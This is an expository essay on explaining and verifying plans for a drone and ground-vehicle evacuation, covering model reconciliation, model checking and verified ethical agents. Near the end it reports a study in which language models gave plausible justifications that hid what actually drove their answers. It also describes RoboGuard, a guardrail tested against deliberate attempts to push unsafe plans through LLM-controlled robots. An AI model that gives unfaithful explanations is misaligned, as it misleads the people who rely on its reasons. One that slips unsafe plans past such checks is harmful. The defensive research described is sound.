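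The group generated 840 altered problems at random to test how long people would wait for answers. For each test problem, the median delay was less than four seconds beyond the original planning time. In 86 cases the planner found no plan within the three or six minutes allowed. Some constraints improved the result. In one problem, a random constraint cut the length of the plan from 256 time units to about 171 because the original plan was poor. A medic who asks "why not?" may therefore be right, and the program should let the operator adopt her plan.

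*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) applies the same idea to systems that combine discrete actions with continuously changing quantities, such as a vehicle's battery charge. Users can ask, for example, whether an action could come later, happen less often or be replaced by another. If a user doubts that the plan is the best available, the program repeatedly changes the problem and replans, halving the range of values it is searching each time. Suppose the operator wants to know how long the drone could look before the UGV, taking River Road, would be late. Eight minutes is too long, four is acceptable, and six and five are too long, so the search narrows to four. The operator learns the limit as well as the fact that a longer check would make the UGV late.

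### Correcting what the listener believes

Comparing two plans does not help much if the medic doubts the numbers. If she thinks the street is empty, a 5% risk of obstruction makes no sense to her. Model reconciliation starts from this difference between her model and the planner's. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that earlier programs mostly explained plans in terms of their own models, which helps only a listener who shares those models.

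Their method uses two planning models, the planner's and the listener's. Write C(π, M) for the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) for the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The planner has a plan π\* that is cheapest in its own model but not in the listener's. An explanation is a set of corrections to the listener's model, all of them true in the planner's model. It is complete if the corrected model M′ satisfies

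C(π\*, M′) = C\*(M′)

Once the listener accepts the corrections, she would choose the same plan herself. The program finds the smallest complete explanation by trying single corrections first, then pairs, and so on, until the plan is the best choice given the corrections.

In the simplest case, the medic knows everything except that a group has gathered at the junction and may block the road. Without the group, driving directly would be the best plan, at six minutes. Once she is told about the group and the 5%, she can see that driving directly breaks the limit and that looking first is the best remaining plan. That one fact is enough to explain the plan, so she does not need to hear about the detector's error rates.

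Suppose, however, that she also mistakenly thinks River Road takes 8 minutes instead of 11 and the drone check takes one minute instead of two. The table gives the average times she would calculate.

| What someone has told the medic | Market Street directly | Look first | River Road | Best plan in her view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 | Market Street |
| The group may obstruct | Over the limit | 7.6 | 8.0 | Look first |
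| The group, and the true length of the check | Over the limit | 8.6 | 8.0 | River Road |
| The group, and the true time for River Road | Over the limit | 8.3 | 11.0 | Look first |
| All three | Over the limit | 9.3 | 11.0 | Look first |

Mentioning the group still makes the plan look right to her. If she then hears over the radio, correctly, that the check takes two minutes, the plan looks wrong again because she is still mistaken about River Road. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further true correction can undo it. The smallest monotonic explanation here has two facts, the group and the time for River Road. It is the better choice for anyone who will keep hearing news during the trip.

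In a block-stacking puzzle with ten differences between the models, the smallest complete explanations contained two or three corrections and the smallest monotonic ones three to five. As the number of differences rose from three to ten, the time needed to find the smallest complete explanation in one puzzle rose from 18 seconds to almost two hours. The researchers made the "human" models by randomly deleting parts from copies of the planner's model, so the tests did not measure real misunderstandings.

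The method also requires the planner to have the listener's model, but there is no record of what the medic believes. If she asks why they don't just drive down Market Street, she probably hasn't heard about the group. The operator can also ask her what she expects. According to the survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), there can be several smallest explanations, and listeners value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory.

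Reconciliation can also leave important false beliefs uncorrected, because it corrects only those that make the plan look wrong. The medic may think the patient compartment has heating when the planner's data show that the heater is broken. If the heater doesn't affect the choice of road, the smallest explanation leaves it out, although she would want to know so that she could fetch more blankets. Someone has to decide separately which facts a listener needs for her own work.

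### When no plan satisfies everyone

Some questions have no satisfying answer because the person asking wants incompatible things. In 2020, Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues proposed answering "why does the plan not do this?" by identifying what every plan that does this must give up. Four wishes in the evacuation illustrate this method.

| Wish | Market Street directly | Look first | River Road |
|---|---|---|---|
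| Risk of lateness at most 2% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Average time under 10 minutes | Yes | Yes | No |
| No drone over the crowd | Yes | No | Yes |
| Arrival within 15 minutes guaranteed | No | No | Yes |

None of the plans satisfies all four wishes. To find out why, a program can remove one wish at a time and check whether any plan satisfies the rest. If none does, it leaves that wish out. Otherwise the wish is part of the conflict, and the program puts it back. Removing the wish about the drone does not help, and neither does then removing the 2% limit. Removing the wish for a low average time does help, because River Road satisfies the remaining wish, a guaranteed arrival. Removing the guarantee instead also helps, so the conflict is between a low average time and a guaranteed arrival.

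If the program removes the guarantee first, it finds another conflict, among the three remaining wishes. A different plan satisfies each pair of wishes, but no plan satisfies all three. A commander who hears only about the first conflict may give up the guarantee and still have no plan, so she should see both conflicts before choosing.

These conflicts hold only for the plans and rules that the planner considered. Choosing the UGV's route at random, with Market Street on two trips in five and River Road on the others, would average 9.4 minutes, with a 2% risk and no drone. The three wishes are incompatible only because the limit applies to each trip once its route is chosen, not to the average.

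Sarwar uses a similar idea when a problem has no solution. His program searches for an irreducible infeasible set, a set of conditions that cannot all hold together, but can if any one is removed. Suppose a burst water main closes River Road. The drone can still detect a warning sign, but the UGV has no other route available, so every possible plan for the trip has a 5% risk of lateness. The closure and the 2% limit form such a set. The commander now knows that flying the drone for longer would not help, and that she has to find another road, relax the limit or hold the UGV back.

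Someone must establish that no plan exists before explaining why. A planner that runs out of time has not proved this, and nobody knows for certain whether the 86 failures that Krarup and colleagues recorded had solutions. Proof is harder when a vehicle's planning problem involves continuous quantities, because no procedure can settle every problem of that kind. Sarwar therefore proposes checking which situations the system can reach within a fixed bound. If the goal is not among them, the operator can say that no plan exists within that bound, but if the planner merely stopped after three minutes, the operator should say only that it found none.

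Sarwar's other method looks for waypoints that lie on every route to the goal. A program can then locate the part of the journey that fails by checking whether the vehicle can reach each waypoint. If every route to the medical post crosses the canal bridge and the battery will last only that far, the program can report "the UGV can reach the bridge but not the post" instead of "no plan". The medic at the post could then send stretcher-bearers to the bridge.

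### Explaining what is still uncertain

*Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, an overview by Baier, Keane and colleagues from a 2026 AI conference, points out that much early work on explainable AI dealt with single decisions, such as labelling an image. Its methods can show what a system responded to, but not how an action serves the goal or what the system will do about the consequences. If software highlights a barrier in the drone's video, the operator can see what triggered the alarm, but not why the UGV turns away from people who will probably let it through.

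The overview lists partial observability and uncertainty about the model among the things that make a plan hard to communicate, but it gives no method for handling them. An explanation of the evacuation plan can state the belief, the condition for each branch, and the information that would change the plan. That information is easy to calculate here if the commander's limit applies again after the drone has looked.

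| Estimated chance of obstruction before the drone looks | Plan |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Market Street directly |
| 2% to 14% | Look first |
| Above 14% | River Road at once |

The table makes the 5% easier to discuss. The medic may think 8% is more realistic, but the plan would be the same, so the difference isn't worth arguing about while the patients wait. If the water company confirms that its truck is due, the estimate might fall below 2% and the UGV could leave immediately.

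The commander should also know how much the plan depends on River Road being clear. If the chance of a blockage there making the UGV late were above 2%, the plan would break the limit whenever the drone saw a warning sign. Nobody has estimated this chance, and it has much less room for error than the estimate for the group, which could nearly triple without changing the plan.

The wording of a branch also matters. After a warning sign, the chance of obstruction is 19%, so the operator should say that the group will probably let the UGV pass but that the remaining risk is too high. The shorter explanation, "We are avoiding a hostile group", would be false in about four out of five cases.

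If the medic has heard both branches beforehand, a turn towards River Road will not look like a change of plan. Real changes of plan are harder to explain, and Baier and colleagues list them as an open question, along with events that the planning model does not cover. Model reconciliation partly addresses the first problem. A medic who understood the plan at 10:40 has, in effect, the planner's model from that time. At 10:50 she needs the smallest set of facts that have changed since 10:40 and make the new plan the best one. This fails for an event that the model cannot represent, such as a patient climbing out.

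Baier and colleagues also suggest that a system can treat explaining as one more action to plan, considering when it happens and the resources it uses. The system could then give a long explanation during the two-minute drone check rather than on the approach to the junction.

In *Explaining Agent Intentions*, Montese (2026) describes explanation as both causal and conversational. An explanation answers a "why" question with some of the causes of an action, and it should be concise, reliable, relevant and understandable. This supports giving the medic a short first answer, "There's a group at the junction and the drone is checking it", and the percentages if she asks. Under this view, the answer can leave out causes but should not name something that was not a cause.

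### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Some ways of generating the words of an explanation keep much closer to the planner's calculation than others. Gavriilidis, Carreno and colleagues, in *Plan Verbalisation for Robots Acting in Dynamic Environments*, filled in sentences from the planning files and progress messages of an underwater inspection robot. If an action fails, their program receives the type of error, the level of risk and details such as the faulty part, then presents the new actions. The text leaves out technical detail so that people who know little about planning can follow it. Because every sentence comes from recorded data, the text is also useful to investigators. But a typical sentence states that the robot has started moving from one point to another and gives little of the reason.

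The program in *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans* (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to giving a reason for choosing a plan. It stores the cost, expected duration and number of tasks of two plans, applies rules to decide which is better, and describes only their differences, at a chosen level of detail.

With only those three properties, however, its account of the evacuation would be accurate but confusing. The direct drive down Market Street is faster on average, has fewer tasks than looking first, and is presumably cheaper, so the chosen plan would look worse on all three. The account would leave out the risk of lateness, which is the reason for the choice. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues say that users can add properties, such as the risk of injury. Whoever sets up the program therefore has to include everything that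 the planner takes into account.

If a neural network has learned what to do by trial and error, there may be no written model to draw on. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on this problem. Some researchers train the system in a readable form, such as a set of rules. Others leave the network as it is and train a second, simpler model to imitate it. The second model can predict the right action for the wrong reason. It can also miss rare cases. For example, a network might avoid Market Street after a warning sign, and also on the 1% of trips when the battery is low. A decision tree that ignores the battery would predict the route correctly on 99% of trips but could not explain the other 1%, which are the trips most likely to puzzle someone.

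Montese's method instead uses observed behaviour to build a graph of how often a vehicle moves from one situation to another. It measures an "intention" as the probability that the vehicle will go on to do a certain desirable thing. It can then answer "Why did the car stop?" with "to avoid a collision". She notes that a high value may mean that the vehicle favours an outcome or only that the outcome is easy to reach. For example, a UGV on a street that leads only to the medical post will score highly for going there, whatever its planner's goal. She is working on a second measure to distinguish the two.

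Language models write the most readable explanations but offer the weakest guarantee that those explanations reflect how an answer was produced. Montese argues that because they learn to predict the next word, the causal connection between their input and output is less reliable. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) provide experimental support for this concern in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They arranged example questions so that the correct answer was always A. The models then became more likely to choose A on new questions, and they justified their answers without mentioning the pattern. Those models are old now, but the experiment shows that a plausible explanation can omit what influenced the answer.

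In the evacuation, a language model could easily write that "the UGV will use River Road if necessary because it is the safer route". This plausible sentence presents an assumption as a finding, since nobody has checked River Road. The model could also write that the UGV is waiting "because the drone has identified a threat", although the drone has not yet reached the junction. A medic has no way of noticing either error, and better prose would make both more convincing.

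The replanning procedure that answers "why not?" can also test a stated reason. The operator changes that reason in the planning model and runs the planner again. If the limit rises from 2% to 6%, the planner sends the UGV straight down Market Street, so the limit was a real reason for waiting. If someone claims that the UGV is waiting because River Road is slow, the operator can cut River Road's travel time by a minute. The plan stays the same, which counts against the claim, though a larger cut might still matter. This test works for a planner with a written model, but less well for a plan that a language model wrote, because changing a few words in the language model's input can alter the plan for unrelated reasons.

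As in planning, a language model should translate and leave the calculation to other software. It can turn the medic's question into a constraint for the operator to confirm, then put the planner's comparison into plain English. Another program should then check that every number and cause in the text appears in the planner's output. If any are missing, the medic should get a clumsier template sentence instead.

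### What an explanation gives away

The explanation that helps the operator most would also help an ambusher. If one overheard the rule "when we see a barrier, we take River Road", he could exploit it without first watching the drone for days.

Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a small explanation leaves out information the listener doesn't need, and compare this to how doctors tell patients less than they tell colleagues. But a small explanation can still reveal sensitive information. The rule about the barrier is only one fact, yet it is more sensitive than a page about the UGV's battery.

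A program that answers "why not?" questions reveals more with each answer. Krarup and colleagues show that a user can narrow the possibilities, one constraint at a time, until only one plan is left. This is useful for an operator, but a thief with a stolen tablet could ask about one junction after another and work out what the planner avoids and how much risk it accepts. The full question menu should therefore require a login, and the service should record the questions and lock out a lost device.

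The same decision can be explained truthfully to different people as follows.

| Listener | Explanation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Commander, before departure | "Looking first averages 9.3 minutes with a 0.5% risk of lateness. Going directly averages 7 minutes with a 5% risk. River Road takes 11 minutes. We have assumed that it is clear, and nobody has checked." | Nothing she asks for |
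| Medic, before departure | "There's a group at the junction. In two minutes we'll know whether you arrive 8 or 13 minutes from now. About one trip in 200 takes 27 minutes." | What the drone is looking for |
| Bystander, after the trip | "The vehicle was carrying two wounded people. A drone filmed the junction to help choose a route. This office is responsible and will answer questions about the film." | The warning sign, the limit and the alternative route |

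If the office answers residents' questions after ordinary trips but refuses after an alarm, anyone can infer from the refusal that the drone saw something. The office should therefore withhold the same details after every trip, whether or not there was an alarm.

Withholding details is different from inventing them. Chakraborti and colleagues require every correction to agree with the planner's own model, noting that a planner could otherwise generate explanations that it "knows are not true". They raise white lies as a subject for research and acknowledge the ethical concerns. White lies are hard to justify in an evacuation. If a medic is told that a street is closed when the drone is actually examining a crowd, she cannot point out that the crowd is waiting for water. If a detail is too sensitive to share, the operator can tell her so.

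### An accurate explanation of a bad plan

None of these methods shows that the planner's model is adequate or that the commander's rules are acceptable.

Suppose River Road has a primary school, and the city's traffic office sent its hours to the evacuation team that morning, but nobody entered them. The drone detects a warning sign, and the UGV sets off along River Road at full speed just as the children come out. When the medic asks why, she hears that River Road takes 11 minutes, that the risk on Market Street was 19%, and that the limit is 2%. Each statement matches the calculation, and replanning with a different limit or risk would confirm that both were real reasons. The plan is still unjustified, because the team had the school's hours and didn't use them.

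A contrastive explanation can even make such a plan look better than it is, because it compares the plan only with the alternative in the question. After an alarm, driving along River Road at full speed is better than taking Market Street. Slowing to walking pace near the school on River Road might be better than either, but the comparison will not include that option unless someone asks about it.

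Some researchers have tried to include moral rules in the explanation. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) presents a program that contrasts the ethical outcomes of two plans. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) extends the approach to let users suggest changes to a plan and see how its ethics would differ. In the method Krarup and colleagues describe, someone first enters values for actions and outcomes and chooses a moral principle. The program then reports whether the plan is permissible under that principle, and why.

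This gets closer to a justification because it names the rule. A commander could see that a plan is permissible under one principle and forbidden under another, which would make a careless choice of principle visible. But the program can weigh only the harms that someone has entered. If the children are not in the model, it will report that the trip along River Road is permissible.

Asking more questions would not reveal them either. A user of Krarup and colleagues' program must phrase every question in the planning model's vocabulary, so the medic could go through the whole menu without finding a question about the school. A resident of River Road would mention the school immediately if someone showed her the route.

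## Verifying the plan before departure

An explanation answers the question someone asks, so a mistake nobody asks about can stay in the plan. A verification program instead tests whether the plan has a given property, such as "the patients reach the medical post", in the planning model. The simplest programs test a single course of events. Others test every course the model allows, calculate how likely a bad outcome is, or examine the software that chooses between plans.

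### Running the plan through the model

A plan validator simulates the plan in the planning model and tests every condition. The best-known validator is VAL, described by Howey, Long and Fox in 2004 and used in most planning competitions. It reads models and plans written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the most common language for this purpose. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) defines exactly what a validator has to test when actions take time. Such an action can have conditions that must hold at its start, at its end or throughout the time in between.

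Suppose the planner proposes the schedule below for trips on which the drone sees no warning sign. (The split of Market Street into two drives of three minutes is invented.)

| Start (minute) | Action | Lasts | Must hold at the start | Must hold throughout | Result at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drone looks at the junction | 2 | Drone is over the junction | Video link works | Junction is checked |
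| 2 | UGV drives to the junction | 3 | Junction is checked, patients are aboard | Market Street is open | UGV is at the junction |
| 5 | UGV drives on to the post | 3 | UGV is at the junction | Market Street is open | Patients are at the post |

A validator rejects this schedule at minute 2. The drive needs a checked junction, and the junction becomes checked at that very instant. The definition does not let an action rely on a fact that another action is changing at the same moment, because the result would depend on which came first. The schedule has the same fault at minute 5. If the planner leaves a gap of a hundredth of a minute each time, the validator proceeds as follows:

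1. At minute 0 it confirms that the drone is over the junction. It tests the video link during the look, and at minute 2 it records the junction as checked.
2. At minute 2.01 it finds the junction checked and the patients aboard, so the drive can start. It tests that Market Street stays open until minute 5.01, when it moves the UGV to the junction.
3. At minute 5.02 it finds the UGV at the junction and starts the last drive. At minute 8.02 the patients are at the post, the goal holds, and the plan is valid.

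The gap matters because a vehicle should not set off on a report that has not yet arrived. Conditions that must hold throughout an action also matter. If the model included a closure of Market Street from minute 4, the plan would fail during the first drive, even though the street was open when the UGV set off.

This run covers one of the look-first plan's three possible courses of events, and the validator can also check the other two. It would accept even the one in which the patients arrive after 27 minutes, because the goal only requires them to be at the post. To catch the delay, the modeller has to add the 15-minute deadline to the goal.

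### Proving the checker correct

A validator is useful because it is simpler than a planner and easier for a person to inspect. Abdulaziz and Koller argue that this advantage shrinks as planning languages gain features. Once actions have durations and overlap, the definition of a valid plan becomes complicated, and so does the program that applies it. The validator VAL is written in C++, in which it is easy to make small errors without noticing them.

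The definition can also be ambiguous. PDDL lets a modeller declare that a place is "either a street or a square". If an action needs "either a street or a bridge", the definition can be read as allowing the place, because it might be a street, or as ruling it out, because it might be a square. Two validators could therefore disagree about the same plan even if neither has a programming error, and one of them might approve a plan that sends a UGV across a market square.

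In 2018 Abdulaziz and Lammich dealt with both problems for plans without durations, and Abdulaziz and Koller extended this work to plans with durations. They wrote the definition of a valid plan in Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking mathematical proofs, so they had to choose one reading of every ambiguous rule. (In the case of the street or square, they chose to reject it.) They then wrote a validator and proved that it implements the definition. A small core of Isabelle checks every step of such a proof, so an error elsewhere in the program can't cause a false proof to be accepted, though it can block a proof. Their definition is also shorter than the original from 2003, which matters because a person still has to read it and agree that it describes a valid plan.

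When a planner reports that no plan exists, a validator cannot confirm this because it has no plan to check. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) addresses this case with certificates that a verified program can check. Such a proof may be more valuable than a validated plan to a commander who is about to relax a limit because "nothing else works".

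### Exploring every state

Ten junctions that can each be open or blocked give 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to validate one by one. A model checker explores every state the model can reach and tests whether a formula holds in all of them. If it doesn't, the checker usually returns a counterexample, a sequence of events that violates the formula.

The formulas use temporal logic, which adds a few letters to ordinary logic. A means "on every possible course of events" and E means "on at least one". G means "at every moment", F means "now or at some later moment", and X means "at the next moment". The sign ¬ means "not", and → means "if … then".

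| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Never enter a closed street | AG ¬closed_street |
| Always eventually reach the collection point | AG AF collection_point |
| After loading patients, always unload them later | AG (loaded → AF unloaded) |

The second formula suits a UGV that shuttles between the collection point, where wounded people wait, and the medical post. Wherever the UGV is and whatever has happened so far, it must still get back to the collection point. Both formulas are needed because a plan to stay parked would satisfy the first one, since a parked vehicle never enters a closed street.

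Suppose the shuttle plan uses only Market Street and has the UGV turn back and try again whenever a group blocks it. The model checker finds that AG AF collection_point fails. Its counterexample is a loop in which the UGV forever approaches, meets the group and turns back. An engineer can repair the plan by sending the UGV along River Road after the second attempt. Alternatively, she can add a fairness condition, which makes the checker ignore runs in which the group blocks the road forever. The formula then holds, although the plan hasn't changed. Fairness conditions are legitimate and often necessary, but this one assumes that the people on Market Street won't block the road forever, and the commander should see that assumption beside the word "verified".

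The formula also sets no deadline, so a UGV would satisfy it however late it reached the collection point. Other temporal logics can specify times and measured quantities. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, present two of the main ones for robots, along with methods that build a plan from the formula instead of checking a finished one. They stress the trade-offs among realistic models, manageable computing times and strong guarantees.

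If a model includes the ten junctions and lets the UGV and the drone each be in any of 12 places with any of ten battery levels, it has nearly 15 million combinations. Every further yes-or-no fact doubles that figure, a growth called state explosion. Modellers usually respond by leaving out details such as battery levels, but the proof then doesn't cover what happens if a battery runs flat.

Researchers have applied model checkers to unmanned aircraft for some time. In *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues modelled a basic control system and used the SPIN model checker to test it against some of the UK's Rules of the Air. They then added probabilities to the model.

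### Checking the 2% limit

Checking the evacuation requires probabilities because the look-first plan does not guarantee that the patients arrive on time. An ordinary model checker would report the 27-minute trip as a counterexample without calculating how likely it is. A probabilistic model checker can test the commander's rule that the probability of ever being late is at most 2%, which a modeller would write as P≤0.02 [F late].

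The patients are late only if the group obstructs and the drone misses it. The checker multiplies the probabilities along that path, 5% by 10%, and gets 0.5%. If the modeller writes *p* for the chance of obstruction and *d* for the share of obstructive groups that the drone detects, the same calculation gives a formula:

risk of lateness = *p* × (1 − *d*)

If the drone detects 90% of obstructive groups, the plan stays within the limit as long as the chance of obstruction is at most 20%. If the chance of obstruction is 5%, the plan stays within the limit as long as the drone detects at least 60% of these groups. These thresholds are more useful to a commander than the 0.5%, because she can ask whether anyone seriously believes the true figures lie beyond them.

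She cannot use up both margins at once. If the chance of obstruction were 10% and the drone detected 60% of obstructions, the risk of an undetected obstruction would be 4%.

| Chance that the group obstructs | Detection rate the plan needs |
|---|---|
| 2% or less | Any |
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 40% | 95% |

The team can also use the thresholds to work out how much testing the detector needs. If the drone recognises nine out of ten obstructive groups in a trial, its true recognition rate is unlikely to be below 60%, because a detector with a rate that low would do this well less than one time in 20. But when only 5% of groups obstruct, the team would have to watch about 200 groups to find ten that do. The team could use actors instead, but would then be testing the drone on people who are pretending.

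If the limit applies again when the UGV turns into Market Street, the 20% falls to the 14% found earlier, and the 60% rises to about 69%.

The formula does not include false alarms. A detector that raised an alarm at every junction would reduce the calculated risk to zero, but every trip would take 13 minutes. If the drone wrongly flagged 40% of peaceful groups instead of 20%, the plan would still pass, but its average trip time would rise from 9.27 to 10.22 minutes. The commander therefore needs to check a second property, such as an average trip time below ten minutes, to detect when false alarms cause too much delay.

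The formula also omits River Road. If a blockage there could also make the UGV late, the plan would stay within the 2% limit at departure only if the chance of such a blockage were below about 6.4%.

A model checker can calculate correctly and still report the wrong risk if its model contains a wrong assumption. If the model assumes that the drone recognises 90% of obstructive groups but it in fact recognises only half, the checker will report a risk of 0.5% every time, when the true risk at departure is 2.5%. A wider safety margin helps with accidental errors like this one, but it offers little protection against groups that learn to hide their barriers.

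### Plans for a drone and a ground vehicle together

Some mistakes arise only when two vehicles work together. Suppose the UGV waits for the drone's report before leaving, while the drone waits for the UGV to leave before taking off. Each instruction is sensible by itself, but together they create a deadlock, in which neither vehicle departs and the patients wait indefinitely.

Schnakenbeck, Sieber and colleagues (2024), in *Prävention und Beseitigung von Fehlerursachen im Kontext von unbemannten Fahrzeugen*, look for mistakes of this kind in mission plans for mixed teams. People still write many of these plans by hand, and the group's own example came from a web form. A plan from a planner may need the check as well, because PDDL cannot always express complex constraints. Schnakenbeck and colleagues say this in passing and do not list the constraints they mean, but the properties they check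 give a fair idea:

- **Contents.** A mission might have to begin with a start command and end with a stop command. A simple search through the plan settles this.
- **Order.** A vehicle that picks something up must put it down later, which has the same form as the formula for loading and unloading patients.
- **Deadlock.** No two vehicles may wait for each other.
- **Conflict.** Two vehicles must not reach for the same object or drive to the same spot at the same time.

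A basic PDDL model describes what each action needs and what the goal is. Most of these requirements concern the course of the whole mission, so a plan can satisfy every action's conditions, reach its goal and still break one of them. (Later versions of PDDL can express some requirements of this kind.)

Schnakenbeck and colleagues translate the plan into GRAFCET, a graphical language that engineers use to program factory machines. Every command becomes a step, and each vehicle has its own chain of steps. If one vehicle has to wait for another, a variable links the two chains. In their example, a UGV carries a parcel out of a factory hall and a UAV flies it over a fence to its destination. The UAV may take off only after the UGV has put the parcel down. The group used a model checker to show that the plan never sends both vehicles to the handover point at the same time and that the UAV can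 get permission to take off.

The formula for the take-off begins with EF, so proving it establishes only that the permission can come, on at least one course of events. Proving a formula with AF would establish that the permission always comes, but that formula would fail if the model allowed the UGV to break down on the way. A commander planning the evacuation would want to know which of the two her engineers had proved.

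The paper reports no state counts or running times, and two short chains of commands are easy to check. It also acknowledges that such a check relies on incomplete and fixed assumptions about the surroundings, so it combines the check with rules that the vehicles apply during the mission.

### Checking the software that decides

A proof about one plan no longer applies when the plan changes. Researchers have therefore tried to verify the program that chooses between plans, so that the result also covers its future choices.

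Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built such a program for an unmanned aircraft in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013). The program is an agent, which stores beliefs and goals and selects plans that fit them. It follows its normal plans, which are assumed to obey the Rules of the Air, as long as they work. If they all fail, it gets alternatives from a planner, which labels each one with the ethical concerns it might violate. The agent then picks the plan whose worst violation is the least serious. If plans tie, it picks the one with fewer violations.

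A retired fast-jet navigator and a private pilot helped devise three emergencies. In one, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. The agent turns left, which damages the runway lights. Turning right might hit a member of staff, and going straight might hit an aircraft with people aboard.

The group repeated the proof for another emergency, in which an unknown aircraft approaches head-on and does not give way. The model checker let the intruder appear or vanish at any moment and tried every order in which the agent's plans might succeed or fail. It confirmed that whenever the agent chose a plan that violated some concern, every untried plan violated a concern at least as serious. Each of the four properties took 21 to 25 seconds to check, and the checker explored 54 states. The planner was a stand-in with a fixed list of alternatives, so the proof covers fewer unexpected situations than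 the paper's title suggests.

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) gives the fuller version, in which the agent provably executes the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". An agent that believes Market Street is empty may therefore drive into the crowd without breaking this guarantee. The guarantee also covers only the plans that the planner suggests.

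The proof also takes the ranking of concerns as given. The text of the 2013 paper ranks a collision with the manned aircraft as the worst outcome of the brake failure, but the program listing beside it has the four ranks in reverse order, probably by accident. Under the paper's rule, an agent with that list would prefer to go straight on and hit the manned aircraft. A proof that the agent obeys its list would succeed with either version.

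A ranking of this kind is also too coarse for the evacuation because it includes whether a plan risks violating a concern, but not how likely or serious the violation is. Driving straight down Market Street and looking first both risk a late arrival, so the agent would treat a 5% risk and a 0.5% risk alike. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) partly address this in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*. They verified a program that predicts the outcomes of a robot's options and removes the less ethical ones. They also exported their model to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, which is the kind of tool that can test a 2% limit.

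Later researchers have tried other ways of stating the rules. Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, classify an autonomous system's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and check the resulting model with temporal-logic queries. This classification is closer than a ranking to how the law describes a driver's duties. According to *Formal Raising* (2026), Ghosh and Smith have also applied this combination of deontic and temporal logic to a UAV and allowed for changes in its surroundings. None of these methods can determine what the rules should be, and *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) raises the question of which properties are worth proving when people disagree about the right answer.

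### Putting the commanders into the model

The people who supervise the vehicles can also cause failures, for example by taking manual control just as a UAV is avoiding a collision. *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023) therefore models the commanders along with the machines. In its disaster scenario, two teams use UAVs to look for casualties. The model has 11 agents: three UAVs, three "bronze" commanders who watch the video and can take over the controls, two "silver" commanders who assign the tasks, two planning programs, and one agent for the environment, including the weather.

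The researchers wrote 31 formulas and tested them with MCMAS, a model checker for systems of several agents. One formula requires that if a UAV loses contact, the silver commander stops the team's other UAV at the next step. Another requires the UAVs to stay on the ground in dangerous weather. Others allow a bronze commander to take manual control only if the UAV is neither avoiding a collision nor low on battery. Some concern what an agent knows, such as whether the commander knows that he cannot take over at that moment.

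MCMAS checked the model, which had about 7 × 10³⁸ reachable states, in 9.5 seconds. Checking a single property of the aircraft agent, which had only 54 states, took longer. The times are hard to compare because the aircraft study ran the agent's real program inside the checker, while MCMAS works on a simplified description and represents huge sets of states with compact formulas instead of listing each state. A proof about the simplified description is quicker to get, but a programmer can still make a mistake when turning that description into working software.

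This study also uses counterexamples as explanations. In one case, a failing UAV has to crash into either a hangar containing the team's own equipment or a public car park, and it asks the silver commander to authorise crashing into the hangar. The formula that requires his authorisation fails. The engineer follows the counterexample state by state and finds that the commander refused. For decisions that involve ethics, the program can also step through the model and list the permitted actions, the forbidden ones, the reasons and the principle it applied.

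A counterexample would also help in the evacuation. If the commander asks how the look-first plan could make the patients late, the checker can return the full sequence of events: the group means to obstruct, the drone sees no sign of this, the UGV enters Market Street, the group blocks it, and the UGV arrives after 27 minutes. This answer would suit the commander or the engineer, but the medic would need a translation. According to the study, answers in ordinary language would serve end users better.

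The commanders in the model are much more reliable than real ones. Every agent immediately sees what all the others do. This is an odd assumption for a scenario that includes lost radio contact, although the researchers say they rely on it only in selected places. The silver commander reacts at the next step. In the model, an agent knows a fact if it is true in every situation the agent could be in, given what it has observed. A tired human commander may have the fact on his screen and not notice it. The engineer also decides in advance how bad each outcome is, and judges by eye whether the model has resolved a dilemma correctly.

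### Checking a language model's plan

Plans from a language model need checking most, because the model can produce a fluent plan that breaks a rule. The basic method is to translate the plan into a sequence of commands and test it against rules written in temporal logic. Until recently, people had to write those rules by hand for each place, which is impractical for a vehicle that enters unmapped streets.

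Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, present a system called RoboGuard that writes the rules on the spot. It works as follows:

1. Before the mission, a designer enters general rules in plain English, such as "do not harm people", and a list of the robot's commands.
2. During the mission, RoboGuard receives the robot's current map, which shows places, objects and the connections between them.
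3. A second language model, separate from the one that plans, applies each rule to the map and writes a formula. If the map shows a group at the junction, the formula might be G ¬goto(junction), meaning "never go to the junction".
4. An ordinary program combines the formulas and turns them into an automaton, a small machine that keeps track of whether the rules still hold.
5. The program feeds the planned commands to the automaton one by one. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the robot may carry out the plan. Otherwise RoboGuard replaces it with behaviour that follows the safety formulas.

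The second language model never receives the user's instructions, so a malicious user cannot use them to make that model ignore the rules.

The group tested RoboGuard in simulation and on a real wheeled robot, with a planner based on GPT-4o. They focused on the worst case, in which someone deliberately tries to get a dangerous plan through. RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robots carried out from 92.3% to less than 2.5%, without impairing their performance on safe plans. Because RoboGuard does not depend on the planner's design, a service could keep using it after switching to a newer model.

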